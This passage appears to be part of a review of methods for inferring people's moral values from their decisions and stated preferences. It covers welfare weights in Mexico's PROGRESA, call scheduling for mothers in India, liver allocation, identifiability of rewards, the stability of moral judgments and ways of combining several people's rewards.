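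Whether benefit is measured in pesos or logarithms determines where concern for the poor enters the model. Suppose consumption rises by 100 pesos in a household that had 500 and in one that had 1,000. The gains are equal in pesos, but in logarithms the poorer household gains 0.18 and the richer one 0.10. If a planner is indifferent between the two households, measuring in pesos gives them equal weights. Measuring in logarithms, the same planner appears to value the poorer household about half as much as the richer one, because the measure already favours the poorer household.

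Björkegren and colleagues also need at least one characteristic that affects how much a household benefits without affecting its welfare weight. Otherwise, welfare weights alone could explain any ranking. They use details of household composition, such as the number of women aged 20 to 34. If households whose composition predicts a larger benefit rank above otherwise similar households, the policy appears to favour larger benefits. The assumption that composition does not affect welfare weights is open to question for PROGRESA, because the score used household structure to predict poverty. A household's composition could have raised its rank for that reason alone.

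Björkegren and colleagues accept that the implied values may differ from what policymakers wanted. The score's designers built it to find poor households, not those that would gain the most, and they may not have known that the money would do more for indigenous families. The researchers suggest that policymakers who dislike the result could change the rule. A revised score from 2003 implied a small positive weight for indigenous households, 0.062, which is close to the median answer of 0.065 in the researchers' 2023 survey of Mexican residents.

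The fitted model also divides the programme's average value among outcomes, attributing about 55% to providing the transfer at all, 45% to higher consumption and less than 1% to health and schooling. Because households choose how to spend the money, the weight on consumption measures how far the value implied by the policy exceeds the households' own. Björkegren and colleagues conclude that the policy was paternalistic. The residents they surveyed also supported some paternalism, but gave children's health more weight than it appears to have had in the implemented policy.

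### Why a sequence can change the answer

PROGRESA's score is a single ranking. Blandin and Kash (2024), in *Learning Fairness from Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, likewise treat each past decision as a one-step process. In their example, an algorithm uses the acceptance records of an admissions board with a reputation for fairness to infer the weights the board gave to accurate predictions and to equal treatment of two groups, measured for instance by the difference in acceptance rates. A modeller can then use those weights to train a system for another setting. Neither method models what happens to the people who must wait.

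Suppose a programme can enrol one household this year and another next year. Household A will gain 3 units whenever it joins. Household B will gain 2 if it joins now and nothing if it has to wait, perhaps because it will have lost its farm by then. A planner who values them equally enrols B first, for a total gain of 5 instead of 3. A modeller who treats this year's decision as a single ranking would infer that B's weight is at least 1.5 times A's, because the planner passed over the larger benefit. In a model that covers both years, enrolling B first is best for any positive weight on B, so the decision is not evidence that the planner favours B.

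A sequential study of PROGRESA would therefore have to estimate how much a delay harms each kind of household and how the transfers change its later needs. It would also need to establish what the designers expected about future enrolment, because leaving a household out for one year is different from leaving it out for good. With several years of decisions, the modeller could then ask whether the weights implied by the 1999 and 2003 scores differ because values changed or because the population's needs changed.

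### Health workers' calls in India

ARMMAN, an Indian non-profit organisation, sends pregnant women and new mothers automated voice messages with health advice. Many stop listening, and about 22% drop out within three months. Each week, health workers can telephone only a small share of the women to encourage them to keep listening. *Decisions and Deployment* (Verma, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2026) describes how ARMMAN and its research partners choose whom to call by modelling the problem as a restless multi-armed bandit.

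The name "restless bandit" comes from slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". Each woman is an arm with her own small decision process. Each week she is either engaged, meaning she listened to at least one message for more than 30 seconds, or not. The probabilities for her state the following week depend on whether the planner calls her. The arms are called restless because women start and stop listening even when nobody calls. The planner can make at most K calls a week and wants as many total weeks of listening as possible.

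The problem can't be solved exactly, because 1,000 women with two states each have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible combinations of states. The usual shortcut, the Whittle index, scores each woman separately. If the planner were paid for every week it didn't call her, her index would be the lowest weekly payment that made not calling her as good as calling her. The planner then calls the K women with the highest indices.

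Suppose two women, Asha and Meera, are not listening at the moment. Assume that a call has no effect on someone who already listens, and that later weeks count almost as much as the next one.

| | Asha | Meera |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of listening next week without a call | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Chance of listening next week after a call | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Chance that she keeps listening once she has started | 0.8 | 0.5 |
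| Extra listening next week from a call | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Extra weeks of listening in total (the index) | 0.67 | 0.43 |

A call does more for Meera next week, but its effect on Asha lasts longer. For Asha, the gain from the call shrinks each week to 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 of its previous size, so the total gain is 0.2 / (1 − 0.7) = 0.67. If a week of listening is worth the same for both, the planner should call Asha.

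If the records show that an expert planner chose to call Meera instead of Asha, the planner must value a week of Meera's listening at least 0.67 / 0.43, or about 1.6, times as much as a week of Asha's. A modeller who looked only at the next week would think Meera was the more efficient choice and would miss the extra weight the planner gave to her listening.

### Learning rewards from edited records

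ARMMAN's model gives a reward of 1 for each week a woman is engaged and 0 otherwise, whoever she is. A manager who wants to favour high-risk women has to change this reward, but choosing suitable rewards for thousands of women by hand is difficult. *IRL for Restless Multi-Armed Bandits with Applications in Maternal and Child Health* (Jain, Varakantham and colleagues, 2024) introduces WHIRL, an algorithm that learns the rewards instead.

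Jain and colleagues have ten weeks of records for 2,127 women, with 71 calls a week. IRL normally needs examples of expert decisions, but no expert can work out the ideal schedule for so many women. They therefore ask the manager for a general directive, such as moving calls towards high-risk women, and edit the past records until the calls follow it. WHIRL treats the edited records as an expert's decisions and adjusts the rewards step by step so that a planner using the Whittle index becomes more likely to make the same calls.

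In simulations, hand-written rewards left 388 of 597 high-risk women with no chance of a call, compared with 7 under the rewards that WHIRL learned. The budget allowed 710 calls over ten weeks, enough in principle for every high-risk woman to get one.

Hand-written rewards probably fail because the reward needed to raise a woman's Whittle index high enough for a call depends on how well she responds to calls. Suppose women need an index of at least 0.4 to be among the 71 whom health workers call, and a call to one high-risk woman produces only 0.1 extra weeks of listening. Doubling her reward from 1 to 2 raises her index to 0.2, which is still too low. She needs a reward of at least 4, while another high-risk woman who responds better to calls may need only 1.5.

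The fitted rewards are high for the women who respond least because they have to make up for the small effect of a call. It would therefore be a mistake to read them as the manager's view of how much each woman matters. The manager asked for calls to high-risk women and may never have considered whether those who respond least should count the most.

WHIRL also encodes a moral view more than it discovers one. The past schedule supplies realistic data, but the priorities come from the manager's directive. This makes the method useful to a manager who knows roughly what a fair schedule would look like but can't translate it into rewards. It provides no evidence about the values behind the original calls.

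Jain and colleagues wrote that WHIRL needed more work before deployment, and there is no sign that ARMMAN has since adopted it. ARMMAN's calling system, SAHELI, went into use in April 2022 and has served more than 350,000 mothers. Verma and colleagues, who describe the project up to summer 2025, still give every woman the same reward for listening and do not mention WHIRL.

It would be hard to infer values from SAHELI's records. *Beyond Listenership* (Dasgupta, Gharat and colleagues, 2025) explains that health workers can call each woman only once, because ARMMAN discourages repeated calls when a woman's listening doesn't change. In the paper's trial, women were eligible only if they had answered at least one automated message in the previous four weeks. A modeller who didn't know these rules would conclude that women have no moral importance once they have been called or if their phones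 are disconnected.

Errors in the estimated effects of the calls would also carry over to the weights if a modeller used those estimates to separate benefit from weight. The developers trained the newer version of the system to choose good calls, even if that made its predictions less accurate. That is sensible for scheduling. In a trial with 3,000 women in each group, the newer version reduced the loss of engagement by 31% compared with no calls, while an older version reduced it by 10%.

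Listening is also only a proxy for health. Dasgupta and colleagues followed 34,453 women and surveyed some of them on 23 questions about health knowledge and behaviour. Women who had received a call were more likely to be taking calcium after the birth and to know their baby's birth weight, both significant at the 5% level. Chance alone would produce about one such result in 23 questions, so the evidence that calls improve health behaviour is encouraging but modest. If calls improve some women's health more than others', weights based on listening will be wrong even when the modeller predicts listening perfectly.

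### Need before benefit in liver transplants

All these methods assume the planner will trade off any aim against any other. Hüyük, Zame and van der Schaar (2022), in *Inferring Lexicographically-Ordered Rewards from Preferences*, instead infer a lexicographic list of rewards, in which the second reward matters only when the first is tied. They treat small differences as ties, whereas Shakerinava and colleagues study lists in which only exact ties count.

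For each reward rᵢ, the probability that option x is significantly better than option y is

P(x ≻ᵢ y) = 1 / (1 + exp[−αᵢ(rᵢ(x) − rᵢ(y) − εᵢ)]),

where εᵢ is the difference that starts to matter and αᵢ is how consistently the planner applies it. The probability that y is significantly better has the same form, and whatever remains is the probability of no significant difference. In that case the comparison moves on to the next reward. With two rewards, x wins with probability

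P(x ≻ y) = P(x ≻₁ y) + P(no significant difference on r₁) × P(x ≻₂ y).

The LORI algorithm searches for the rewards and thresholds that make the observed choices most likely. It therefore infers which aim comes first rather than requiring it as an input.

Hüyük and colleagues applied it to liver allocation in the United States, using patients on the waiting list in 2019. They treated each transplant as a preference for the recipient over the others who were waiting. With 4,070 patients and 3,942 livers, this gave 2,450,718 comparisons. They estimated each patient's need from how long the patient would survive without a transplant, and the benefit from how many days of life the transplant would add.

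A single reward function fitted to the same data treats one day of need as worth about 1.6 days of benefit, however much the patients differ. If one patient would die 90 days sooner than another without a transplant, the other could still have the stronger claim if they would gain at least 143 more days from a transplant than the first. The first reward inferred with LORI depends almost entirely on need, and the second almost entirely on benefit. The first starts to matter when patients differ in need by about 65 days. Hüyük and colleagues conclude that beyond this point the needier patient is guaranteed the organ, however much more the other would benefit.

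"Guaranteed" is too strong for the fitted model. At a difference of 90 days, the model gives a 59% probability that the first reward favours the needier patient, a 31% probability that it favours neither and a 10% probability that it favours the other patient. If the other patient would benefit far more, the needier one gets the liver only about 59% of the time. The 65-day threshold is where need becomes more likely than not to decide who gets the liver.

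The order of the two rewards fits how American transplant programmes work. They offer a liver according to a score that measures how sick each patient is, and the patient's doctors may then decline it and wait for a more suitable one. Need therefore comes first, and different people consider benefit afterwards. LORI may have recovered the order of these steps rather than anyone's view of what patients are owed. The score also doesn't measure how much a patient would gain, so a low weight on benefit doesn't show that the people who designed the rule considered it unimportant.

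Here too, the records can give a wrong picture of which options were available. A liver has to match the patient's blood type and size, and distance matters. If some of the comparisons include patients who could not have used the liver, the model counts a medical obstacle as a preference.

Hüyük and colleagues tested LORI's accuracy in a simulation of cancer treatment. The simulated experts' first priority was to keep the average white blood cell count above a safe level, and their second was to make the tumour as small as possible. LORI predicted 92.4% of new preferences correctly, compared with 89.1% for a single reward function fitted to the same data. This shows that the method works when preferences are lexicographic. The true preferences in the liver study are unknown, so it is less clear that two ordered rewards describe those decisions better than one.

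LORI can also represent cyclic preferences, which no single reward function can. Suppose that patients P, Q and R would live 20, 70 and 120 days without a transplant, and that a transplant would add 100, 200 and 300 days respectively. The fitted model favours Q over P and R over Q, because each pair differs in need by less than 65 days and so benefit decides. But it favours P over R, because they differ by 100 days and so need decides. Such a model may describe past decisions accurately, but when all three patients are waiting for the same liver, the planner needs a further rule to choose between them.

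## Testing whether an inferred reward is right

Collecting more answers will not correct every mistake in an inferred reward. Several reward functions may fit the same choices equally well, people may compare plans differently from how the choice model assumes, and they may reason in ways that weights cannot express. Their answers also change from one day to the next. A good fit doesn't rule out any of these problems, but a planner can test for all of them.

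### Rewards that fit the same choices

A reward function is identifiable if observing enough choices would distinguish it from every other reward function. Often, no number of choices is enough. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows which changes to a reward function leave a given kind of data unchanged.

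One such change is to add a constant to the reward for every phase. In the two-group example, every plan has three phases, so every total rises by the same amount and no comparison changes. In the linear form, adding the constant is equivalent to raising both groups' weights by the same amount. Raising the weights from 15 and 10 to 20 and 15 adds 1 point to each phase, whichever group the planner serves. AAA beats AAB by 1 point under either pair, and also under weights of 5 and 0, which would mean that curing B's members is worth nothing. The answers therefore determine only the difference between the weights.

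Thresholds help because once A has passed its threshold, another phase for A earns nothing, so comparing it with a phase for B shows what B's cures are worth in themselves. With a threshold of 0.4 for A, AAB scores 2 points more than AAA if the weights on A and B are 15 and 10, and 3 more if they are 20 and 15. A question in which one plan wastes some doses would also work.

The constant matters most when the planner can also decide when to stop. With weights of 5 and 0, the planner would gain nothing by continuing after A has had enough. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives a similar example, in which an agent loses 1 point for every step it takes to reach a goal. If it gained 1 point per step instead, the best policy would be never to reach the goal, but comparisons between routes of equal length would give the same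 results.

The overall size of the weights doesn't affect the ranking of plans either, so it can't be inferred from the answers of a respondent who never makes a mistake. Skalse and colleagues show that it can be inferred if the respondent makes Bradley–Terry errors of a known strength. Errors therefore make a respondent's answers more informative, but only if the errors follow the Bradley–Terry formula.

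Potential shaping is harder to spot. The modeller picks any number h(s) for each state s and adds γh(s′) − h(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Suppose γ is 1, and h is 5 in the state (0.2, 0) and zero everywhere else. Entering that state then adds 5 to the reward, and leaving it subtracts 5.

| Plan | Original rewards | Shaped rewards | Total under both |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAA | 3, 3, 0 | 8, −2, 0 | 6 |
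| AAB | 3, 3, 2 | 8, −2, 2 | 8 |
| BAA | 2, 3, 3 | 2, 3, 3 | 8 |

Both reward functions rank complete three-phase plans identically, so they lead to the same choice of plan, and comparing such plans cannot distinguish them. But under the shaped rewards, giving the first phase to A looks four times as valuable as giving it to B. That would mislead a planner who looks only one phase ahead, or anyone who reads the rewards as an explanation of the stakeholder's values. Asking the stakeholder to compare shorter plans as well would reveal the difference. A reward function with one weight and one threshold per group cannot represent the shaped rewards, so choosing that form rules them out by assumption.

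Observed behaviour is consistent with even more reward functions than comparisons are. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* characterises the set of rewards under which a given policy is optimal. If γ is slightly below 1, a planner who serves A up to 0.4 and then B could have weights of 15 for A and 10 for B, or of 30 and 10. Which pair is correct makes no difference until circumstances change. If new clinics allow one phase to reach 0.4 of B's members but still only 0.2 of A's, a planner with the first pair of weights should start with B, which earns 4 points against 3 for A. With the second pair, the planner should still start with A, which earns 6 points against 4 for B.

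Ambiguity is harmful only if the candidate rewards lead to different decisions. A planner can test for this by taking several rewards that fit about equally well and comparing the best plan under each in the conditions where they will be used. Moving to new conditions can be risky. Skalse and colleagues prove that if the reward may depend on the state an action leads to, many kinds of data place almost no limit on the reward's value where the effects of actions have changed.

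### Groups whose shares move together

Overlapping groups cause a similar problem. Suppose that in every question the cured shares of the compliant and the medically vulnerable rise by the same amount, z, and both stay below their thresholds. Together they contribute

w₁z + w₂z = (w₁ + w₂)z,

so the answers can reveal only the sum of the two weights. Weights of 12 and 2, 7 and 7, or 2 and 12 all fit equally well. If the modeller starts with the same beliefs about both groups, the averages will be 7 and 7. Someone who cares almost entirely about vulnerable patients will then appear to care equally about compliance.

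This problem is visible in the sample of plausible weights, though not in their averages. One weight is high whenever the other is low, and their sum hardly varies. A planner can also find the problem before surveying anyone by calculating, for each question, how much the two plans differ in the share of each group that is cured. If one group's difference is always the same multiple of another's, no number of answers will determine the two weights separately.

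To tell whether stakeholders reward curing vulnerable people or curing people who followed the health advice, the planner has to ask about a plan that cures vulnerable people who ignored the advice, or people who followed it but are not vulnerable. If no feasible plan could do either, the ambiguity doesn't affect the decision, but the planner still shouldn't report that stakeholders reward compliance.

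### Judging a plan by what it leaves possible

The Bradley–Terry model used so far assumes that people compare the total rewards of two plans. Knox and colleagues doubt this. In one of their examples, two short routes have the same total reward, but one leads towards the destination and the other away from it. Most people would presumably prefer the first.

Knox and colleagues propose that people judge a plan by its regret, which is how far it falls short of the best that was possible. If V*(s) is the most reward a planner could still earn from state s, then in a deterministic model

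regret(τ) = V*(start) − [G(τ) + V*(end)].

The probability of choosing a plan then depends on how much lower its regret is, through the same formula as before.

Suppose the two-group programme lasts six phases and the stakeholder compares plans for the first three. The weights are 15 and 10, the thresholds are 0.4 and 0.8, and there is no discounting.

| First three phases | Reward so far | Most that three more phases can add | Best final total | Regret |
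|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAB | 8 | 6 | 14 | 0 |
| BBB | 6 | 8 | 14 | 0 |
| AAA | 6 | 6 | 12 | 2 |

Someone who compares totals would choose AAB over BBB 88% of the time and be indifferent between BBB and AAA. Someone who compares regret would be indifferent between AAB and BBB, since A can still catch up, and would choose BBB over AAA 88% of the time, because AAA wastes a phase. If a modeller read the second person's answers as comparisons of totals, weights of 10 and 10 would fit them perfectly, and the inferred reward would give A no priority. The title of *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) describes this kind of mistake ("advantage" is regret with the sign reversed).

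Knox and colleagues tested the two models with a delivery game on a grid. They taught participants what each square and object was worth, then asked them to choose between pairs of short routes. After excluding people who had misunderstood the task or paid too little attention, they had 1,812 preferences from 50 people. The average prediction loss (lower is better) was 0.57 for regret, 0.62 for total reward and 0.69 for a coin toss. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of 57%, 54% and 50% for the answers participants actually gave. Regret predicted better, but neither model predicted individual answers well. The participants were also trying to maximise a score, which is quite different from judging what is fair.

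The models make the same predictions when the plans are deterministic, start from the same state and run to the end of the programme. The epidemic survey met the first two conditions. It met the third only if respondents thought nothing would happen after the last phase. They saw how many people would remain susceptible, which may have prompted some to think ahead. A planner could test this by asking about the same pair of plans twice, saying once that supplies run out after the last phase and once that three more phases will follow. People who care only about the total so far would give the same answer both times.

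How a survey presents the options can also change which comparison people make. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) used the same kind of game and taught everyone the same rewards. When the screen showed each route's total or its regret, people's answers moved towards whichever figure they saw, although nobody had told them to use it. Training people to calculate one of the figures had a similar effect. When participants then moved to an unfamiliar game, the training in totals still influenced their answers, but the training in regret did not. Changing only the wording of the question had significant effects in some settings but not others.

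These results suggest that people with the same values may answer differently depending on the display. A planner could train respondents to fit the assumed model, as Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues recommend when the goal is to teach a machine. Training is riskier in a moral survey because no one knows the respondents' rewards in advance, and teaching people how to judge a plan may change what they value.

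### Separating values from mistakes

Suppose an official always serves A before B. The official may think A should come first and choose accordingly. Or they may think B should come first and always choose the worst option by their own values, or have no view and follow a habit. All three explanations predict the same allocations.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that any reward function is compatible with any behaviour, given a suitable account of how the person turns values into actions. This holds because one possible account is that the person would do the same thing whatever they valued. Watching the person in more situations doesn't necessarily help identify the right reward function.

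Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't help either. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Describing the habit takes little more than describing the behaviour. The official who always picks the worst option is about as simple to describe as the one who always picks the best, since two minus signs turn one into the other. A realistic account, with particular values and biases, takes longer to describe than the habit. This part of the argument is less formal, because program length depends on the programming language.

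Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that inference needs assumptions about people's values or reasoning that observation alone cannot supply. They also point out that people often agree about when someone is being irrational, so people must already share some of these assumptions. Even modest assumptions help a lot in a survey. For example, if the planner assumes that every respondent would rather cure more people than fewer, the survey can include a few pairs of plans in which one plan cures more people in every group. Respondents who reliably choose that plan are neither picking the opposite of what they value nor answering out of habit.

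Systematic mistakes are a more practical concern. If a chart shows gains as percentages, a respondent who sees bars of equal height for veterans and the elderly may treat the two gains as equal, even though the elderly group is much larger and the respondent values every life equally. This misreading would appear in the fitted weights as a preference for veterans. Presenting the same plans both as percentages and as numbers of people would reveal the problem. If the answers differ, the planner can show the respondent both and ask which answer they stand by. This also relies on the assumption that people's considered answers reflect their values better than their first ones.

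### Answers that change

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, measured how often people change their minds about which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. Online participants judged 60 pairs of patients in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the pairs appeared in every session, with the patients and their details in a different order so that people would be less likely to recognise them. The analysis included 19 people in the first study and 52 in the second, where the patients differed in years of life gained, elderly dependants, time on the waiting list, working hours and obesity.

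When almost everyone agreed about a pair, participants gave their own usual answer at least about 99% of the time. In controversial cases, they departed from it 10–18% of the time on average, according to the abstract. For the individual pairs that clearly divided participants, the rates were 10–14%. In the second study, 47 of the 52 people changed their answer to a repeated pair at least once.

In the second study, people took longer over answers that departed from their usual ones, so haste doesn't seem to explain the changes. For one pair, these answers took an average of 13.7 seconds, compared with 9.1 for the usual ones. People were also less consistent when their fitted weights gave the two patients similar scores, which suggests that they found those choices close.

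In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) repeated the exercise on a larger scale. Of 1,410 participants, 404 gave valid answers in at least three of the five sessions. Patients now differed in up to eight respects, and the six repeated pairs appeared twice per session. On average, people changed their answers 6–20% of the time, depending on the pair, and more often when each patient had several points in their favour. Because the analysis leaves out everyone who dropped out early, the people it includes may have been more conscientious than most.

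### How instability distorts the weights

Suppose a stakeholder's true reward gap between two plans is 3 points, so the Bradley–Terry model predicts that they will choose the better plan 95.3% of the time. Now suppose 15% of their answers flip at random. The better plan then wins

0.85 × 0.953 + 0.15 × 0.047 = 81.7%

of the time. A modeller who doesn't know about the flips would infer a gap of ln(0.817 / 0.183), or about 1.5. Noise therefore looks like weak conviction.

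It also distorts the relative sizes of the gaps. A true gap of 1 would look like 0.67, and a gap three times as large would look only a little more than twice as large. No gap could look larger than 1.73. A modeller can correct for this by adding a flip rate to the choice model and estimating it from easy questions that the survey repeats.

The kidney studies suggest that the flip rate is much lower than 15%. If people flipped answers at random regardless of the question, they would also do so in easy cases, where Boerstler and colleagues found that answers changed only about 1% of the time. With a 1% flip rate, a reward gap of 3 would still be estimated as 2.8. Most of the instability occurred in close cases, where the Bradley–Terry model already predicts it. At a gap of 1.8, for example, the model predicts that people will choose the less preferred answer 14% of the time.

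A view that changes between sessions is a different problem. Someone might favour caregivers by 3 points on Monday and the elderly by 3 points on Thursday. A survey on either day would show a firm conviction, and repeating a question within a session wouldn't reveal the change.

Boerstler and colleagues fitted a separate model to each person's answers from each session to see how much whole patterns of judgment vary. In the second study, two models of the same person agreed on 80% of all possible pairs, while models of two different people agreed on 73%, so judgments varied only slightly more between people than between one person's sessions. Some of this variation comes from fitting a model to so few answers. When simulated respondents followed a fixed rule without errors, models from different sessions still agreed on only 89% of pairs. Having so few answers could explain more than half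 of the disagreement between a person's sessions, although real people may not follow such a rule. A planner with only 20 answers per person should therefore be cautious about claiming that two stakeholders hold different views.

Keswani and colleagues also found that models of the same person agreed slightly less when the sessions were further apart. They split participants at the median on two measures: how consistently each person answered the repeated pairs, and how closely that person's models agreed from session to session. The 147 people above the median on both tended to rely more and more on whatever mattered most to them. The 153 below it on both kept changing how much weight they gave to different details. A neural Bradley–Terry model's error rate on held-out answers was 16 percentage points higher for the second group. Predictions for that group also generally got worse as more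 questions came between the training data and the answer being predicted.

A planner has to decide which changes in people's answers should count. People who come to rely on fewer details may have worked out what they think, which would make their later answers the better guide, or they may just be tired, which would be a reason to trust the earlier ones. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers cannot tell which from choices alone and need to ask people for their reasons.

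### Reasoning that the weights leave out

Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 members of the American public for *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* Participants imagined serving on a hospital committee writing rules for kidney allocation. They explained which facts about a patient should matter, then thought aloud while choosing one patient from each of three pairs.

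Ten of the 20 participants used thresholds or other non-linear rules. Some cared whether a patient had dependants but not how many. Others gave weight to waiting time only after about five years, because they had heard that people on dialysis live for 5 to 10 years on average. This makes it more plausible that moral reasoning involves thresholds, but these thresholds apply to facts about a single patient, so they are not evidence that people think a group has had enough once 40% of it has the cure.

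A linear model can misrepresent nonlinear preferences without any obvious sign of error. Suppose a participant gives a patient 2 points for having at least one child and nothing for further children. The participant would choose a parent of one over a childless patient 88% of the time, and a parent of two over a parent of one 50% of the time. A model with a single weight per child, fitted to equal numbers of both questions, would predict 69% for each. This would wrongly suggest that the participant gives moderate weight to every child. The only clue would be that the predictions are too low for the first kind of question and too high for the second.

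Other participants made the importance of one fact depend on another. For some, a patient's children mattered only if they were young. One participant gave waiting time more weight when the patients were similar in other respects. Several ignored small differences, or looked at the second most important fact only when the patients were close on the most important one, much as the lexicographic model of liver allocation assumes. A sum of separate terms cannot represent any of these rules exactly.

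Some also thought that patients who had behaved irresponsibly should have a weaker claim, while others mentioned past drinking or smoking only as a sign of whether a patient would look after the new kidney. Both views could lead to the same choice and the same weight. They would imply different priorities for a patient who had drunk heavily but since recovered, so a planner who wants to know which view a stakeholder holds has to ask about such a case.

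Four participants changed their minds during the interview. One first said that working hours shouldn't matter, then began to use them as a sign of how well a patient would live after the transplant. Six were uncertain about their judgments, and some said that more information might change their answers. If a planner repeated the questions later, some of these people would probably answer differently, and the changes would look like noise even though they came from further thought.

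The interviews cannot show how common each kind of reasoning is, since there were only 20 participants. People in the earlier study had often changed their answers on two of the three pairs, so the choices were probably harder than usual. People may also describe their reasoning as more orderly than it is. Many participants said weighing the facts against one another came closest to what they did, but none could give precise weights. Some confused how they had decided with the policy they would recommend.

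### Five tests

A planner can build the following tests into a survey like the one about the epidemic:

- Repeat some questions, both in the same sitting and a week later, with the plans in a different order. Include an easy pair to estimate how often people answer carelessly. If someone's answers agree within each sitting but differ between sittings, their view has probably changed.
- Hold back some choices from the fitting and predict them. The standard to aim for is people's own consistency, because if respondents give their usual answer 86% of the time, no model can do better on those pairs. Five held-back answers reveal little about one person, but from 33 people they would measure average accuracy to within about 7 percentage points.
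- Fit rival forms of the reward to the same answers, such as fixed priorities, a concern for balance, a penalty for deaths, or choice by regret. Compare them on held-back pairs where they make different predictions.
- Ask for written reasons, and have people who haven't seen the fitted rewards read them. A reason that appears often but matches no feature, such as the number of deaths, shows what the model is missing.
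- Show respondents the plan that their fitted reward ranks first, next to one based on another person's reward, without saying which is which. Someone who prefers the other plan can explain what is wrong with their own. If the planner showed only one plan and called it theirs, many people might simply agree.

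## Combining several people's rewards and planning with them

A planner who has fitted and tested a reward function for each of 33 people still has only one supply of doses to allocate. The planner could average the reward functions. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* quotes a 2017 position paper by Conitzer and colleagues, who argue that combining many people's moral views may give better results than following any one person's, because individual mistakes cancel out. Mistakes that most people share do not cancel out, as the Seattle dialysis committee's reliance on social worth shows. Averaging also requires everyone's rewards to be on a common scale. Chen and colleagues averaged their respondents' rewards only for display and left open how a planner should combine them to make a decision.

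### The average depends on the scale

Suppose one person has weights of 15 for A and 10 for B, and another has weights of 1 and 4. The weights average to 8 and 7, which favours A. If the planner first rescales each person's weights to add up to 1, they become 0.6 and 0.4 for the first person and 0.2 and 0.8 for the second. These average to 0.4 and 0.6, which favours B.

A third method rescales each person's scores so that their worst plan gets 0 and their best gets 1. The table shows the sum of the two people's scores under each of the three methods, using the linear form without thresholds or discounting.

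| Plan | First person's score | Second person's score | Sum | Sum with rescaled weights | Sum with scores from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAA | 9 | 0.6 | 9.6 | 0.48 | 1 |
| AAB | 8 | 1.2 | 9.2 | 0.56 | 1 |
| BBA | 7 | 1.8 | 8.8 | 0.64 | 1 |
| BBB | 6 | 2.4 | 8.4 | 0.72 | 1 |

The best plan is AAA under the first method and BBB under the second, and all the plans tie under the third. The answers don't show which method is right. The first person may have larger weights because they care more, or because they answered more consistently.

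Making the weights add up to 1 can also give different results for weights that predict the same answers. When every plan has the same number of phases, weights of 1 and 4 predict the same answers as weights of 11 and 14. But the second pair rescales to 0.44 and 0.56, and the average of the two people's weights now favours A. The third method avoids this because adding a constant to all of someone's scores doesn't change where each plan falls between their worst and best. It also gives everyone the same influence, however strongly they feel. Some would call that fair, but others would object that a person who barely cares which group goes first should count for less than someone who thinks the choice is a grave injustice.

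The Nash product multiplies people's scores, so its ranking of plans doesn't depend on the units of each person's scores, but it does depend on where zero is set. With the scores in the table, BBB has the highest product, 14.4. If each person's worst plan is scored as zero instead, AAB and BBA tie at 1.2, and AAA and BBB both get 0. Hassanzadeh and colleagues use a weighted Nash product in which the supplier sets each party's weight. A planner could likewise state openly how much each stakeholder counts, which would at least let people dispute the weights.

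### One reward fitted to everyone

If a planner tries to avoid choosing a scale by pooling everyone's answers and fitting a single Bradley–Terry reward, that reward still combines people's views in a particular way. It ranks options by their Borda count, the average probability that an option wins against the others. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove this in *Distributional Preference Learning*. They treat the identity of the person answering as "hidden context", their term for anything that affects the answers but is missing from the model.

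Suppose 60% of respondents rank AAA first, AAB second and BBB last. The other 40% think A has had enough after two phases, and rank AAB first, BBB second and AAA last.

| Plan | Preferred to AAA by | Preferred to AAB by | Preferred to BBB by | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAA | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| AAB | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| BBB | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The pooled reward ranks AAB first, although most people prefer AAA. The fitted model predicts that people choose AAB over AAA about 58% of the time, but only 40% do. If the survey had left out BBB, which nobody ranks first, AAA would have ranked first. The planner's choice of which plans to include can therefore determine which plan ranks first.

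AAB may well be the better compromise, since nobody ranks it last. But the Borda count selects it using only ranks, not how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about grants for poor students. Leaving out this information spares the majority a small inconvenience and seriously harms the minority, but the pooled reward is still higher when the chatbot leaves it out.

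They also prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average utility from such comparisons, even with unlimited data. The pooled reward gives that ranking if people's disagreements about each option are independent and follow the same distribution. This condition is unlikely to hold in the epidemic, where people would probably disagree much more about giving everything to one group than about sharing.

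The Borda count also gives people a reason to misreport their views. If the 60% falsely claimed to prefer BBB to AAB, AAB's average would fall to 40% and AAA would win with 60%. This matters in a real epidemic, where respondents may belong to the groups waiting for the cure.

The exact Borda count result assumes that the planner asks about randomly chosen pairs and that the reward can give each option any score. Chen and colleagues chose informative pairs and used a restricted form of reward, so pooling their respondents' answers would not have produced an exact Borda count. The pooled reward would still have depended on which questions they asked. Fitting a separate reward to each person avoids mixing different people's views, but it can still mix one person's views if they change their mind between sessions.

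Siththaranjan and colleagues instead learn a distribution of scores for each option, so that a wide spread reveals disagreement. They tested this on comparisons of chatbot replies that human raters had judged for either helpfulness or harmlessness, without labeling which standard applied to each judgment. The method still detected the conflict between the two standards. In one version, the observed features explained only 53% of the variation in scores for the combined data, compared with 89% for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data.

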